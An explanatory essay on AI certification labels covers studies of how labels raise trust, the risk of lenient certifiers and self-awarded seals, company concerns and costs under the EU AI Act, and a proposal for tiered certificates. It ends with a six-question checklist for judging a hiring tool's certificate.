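Certification labels seem to increase people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and ran a census-representative survey of 302 that covered low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. In the survey, a label significantly increased both trust and willingness to use the AI at either level of stakes, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that doubts about a system's performance are harder to settle.

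The survey measured reactions to described situations, not what people do when choosing a product. It also could not show whether the additional trust was deserved, since people would probably have trusted a bad system more, too, if it had carried the label.

Suppose an employer can choose among 100 hiring tools, half of them good. A strict certifier approves 45 of the good tools and 5 of the bad ones, so 90 per cent of its certified tools are good. A lenient certifier approves the same 45 good tools and 30 bad ones, so only 60 per cent are good, which is little better than the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. If both certifiers use an attractive green label, they may well increase the employer's trust by the same amount.

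Certified products can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) found that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of trust seals at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. He argued that the issuer did little to verify applicants, so its seal was most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. Something similar could happen with AI if a certificate costs little and every applicant passes.

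Consumers also have to tell credible certificates from self-awarded ones. Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?*, cite a study of sustainability labels on large German shopping sites. Only 14 per cent of the products labelled as sustainable had a credible seal checked by a third party. Two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded itself. A shopper who knows this has good reason to ignore all such labels, including the credible ones.

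The white paper by Baeva and colleagues presents eight theses that a group of experts developed in workshops between January and May 2023. It includes no consumer survey of its own. The experts want certificates to name the certifier, the criteria and the test procedure, with a simple version for lay readers and a detailed one for specialists. They also suggest that accredited certifiers could share a single protected label. That would reduce the confusion, but a lenient certifier could benefit from the reputation of the strict ones, so the label would need consistent checks behind it.

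How much information people want depends on the product. Baeva and colleagues expect parents to want far more detail about a product for their children than customers want about AI in an online shop. They also count people as consumers if AI affects them, even if they don't use it themselves. A rejected job applicant never saw the hiring tool's certificate and could not have chosen another tool. A certificate is useful to such applicants only if it influences the employer or helps them complain.

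### What companies worry about

Companies have to decide whether a certificate is worth the trouble. For the Fraunhofer white paper *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed eight experts from manufacturing, education, consultancies and affected associations before lawmakers adopted the AI Act. The interviewees wanted to know when they would need an outside certificate and when they could assess themselves, how long a certificate would last and which changes would invalidate it. They worried about queues at certifiers and the effort involved, particularly for small firms. They also wanted the requirements to be the same in every member state.

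Eight interviews are too few to show how common these worries are, and Kutz and colleagues collected no cost figures. But most of the complaints were about uncertainty, which lawmakers can reduce without lowering the requirements. The AI Act has since settled several of the questions, including how long a notified body's certificate lasts, though the risk of queues remains. The interviewees also thought that most companies were not ready for the Act.

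In estimates published with its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected compliance for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a new quality management system far higher, at €193,000 to €330,000. These estimates are old and concern a draft of the law. If an examiner costs €1,000 a day, the verification estimate covers three to seven and a half days of work. That may be enough to review documents and repeat a few tests, but it would not be enough to collect and label thousands of new cases.

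The figures also explain why small providers object most. A start-up with one product cannot spread the cost of its quality management over many products, as a company with 50 can. A voluntary system certificate may suit the start-up better, provided the customer wants a certificate and will accept a narrow one.

### The case for going beyond the law

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think customers would want certificates that showed something worth knowing. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars lose out. Similarly, an AI company that spends heavily on safety cannot charge more for it if a careless competitor makes identical claims. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger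 responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

The paper distinguishes between responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal process, and trustworthy AI, which concerns how a system affects people once it is in use. It compares ten existing schemes and laws, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve. The researchers therefore propose tiered certificates. The lowest tier would rest on evidence that careful companies already have, and higher tiers would require increasingly good evidence of benefit. The Digital Trust Council published the paper and at least one of its authors works there, so it is best read as the case for one side.

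One objection is that companies cannot yet measure what such a certificate would require. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that the leading AI laboratories already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which outsiders only need to standardise and verify. This is a fair answer for the lowest tier at a large laboratory, but a much weaker one for a company with 12 employees and no monitoring logs, and for the higher tiers. Showing that triage software benefits patients, for example, requires comparing their recovery with that of similar patients treated without it. Hospitals know how to run such studies, but the results can take years, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

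Another objection is that regulation is more legitimate than certification, since legislators answer to voters and can enforce their decisions. The paper replies that law sets the minimum, standards translate it into technical detail, and certificates confirm that a product meets the standards. Certificates can also provide a signal while the law catches up. As an example of official interest, the paper mentions a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations.

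In Europe, by contrast, the law came first, and the missing standards are delaying the rest of the process. A voluntary certificate could still be useful in the meantime, though the eventual standards may differ from the criteria its certifier chose.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think the most practical objection is that buyers may not care about certificates, because they choose by price, speed or brand. They propose building certificates into purchasing rules, insurance and investors' checks. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary American audit of how service companies protect customer data, which became almost compulsory once large customers started asking for it. The same could plausibly happen with AI sold to banks and hospitals. But a purchasing department that needs a certificate for its files may accept the cheapest one, which would reward lenient certifiers unless the purchasing rules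 specified what the certificate had to contain.

### Six questions to ask about a certificate

A buyer can judge whether a certificate is useful without understanding neural networks. The table shows the kinds of answers to look for, again using a hiring tool as the example.

| Question | Useful answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Version 4.2, with the model and settings named | "Our platform" |
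| Which use? | Shortlisting applicants for office jobs in Germany, with a recruiter reading every CV | "Human resources" |
| Which criteria? | A gap of less than five points between qualified men and women; the developer set the limit | "Fair and trustworthy" |
| What evidence? | The certifier's own test on 20,000 new applications, with results for each group | "Extensive testing" |
| Who checked? | A certifier accredited for this kind of product certification, which the vendor chose and paid | "Independent experts" |
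| Until when? | 30 June 2028, or earlier if the vendor changes the model | No date |

The buyer should ask both the vendor and the certifier the questions, and check that their answers match. Some details may be confidential, but the version number, the certified use and the expiry date rarely need to be. If the vendor refuses to name the criteria, the buyer cannot know what the tool passed and should treat it as uncertified.

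A good answer to one question does not make up for a poor answer to another. For example, a test on office workers in Germany is not much help to a Spanish hospital hiring nurses, even if the certifier is well qualified.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not specify a tested version, so the buyer should instead ask which departments it covers and when the auditor last visited.
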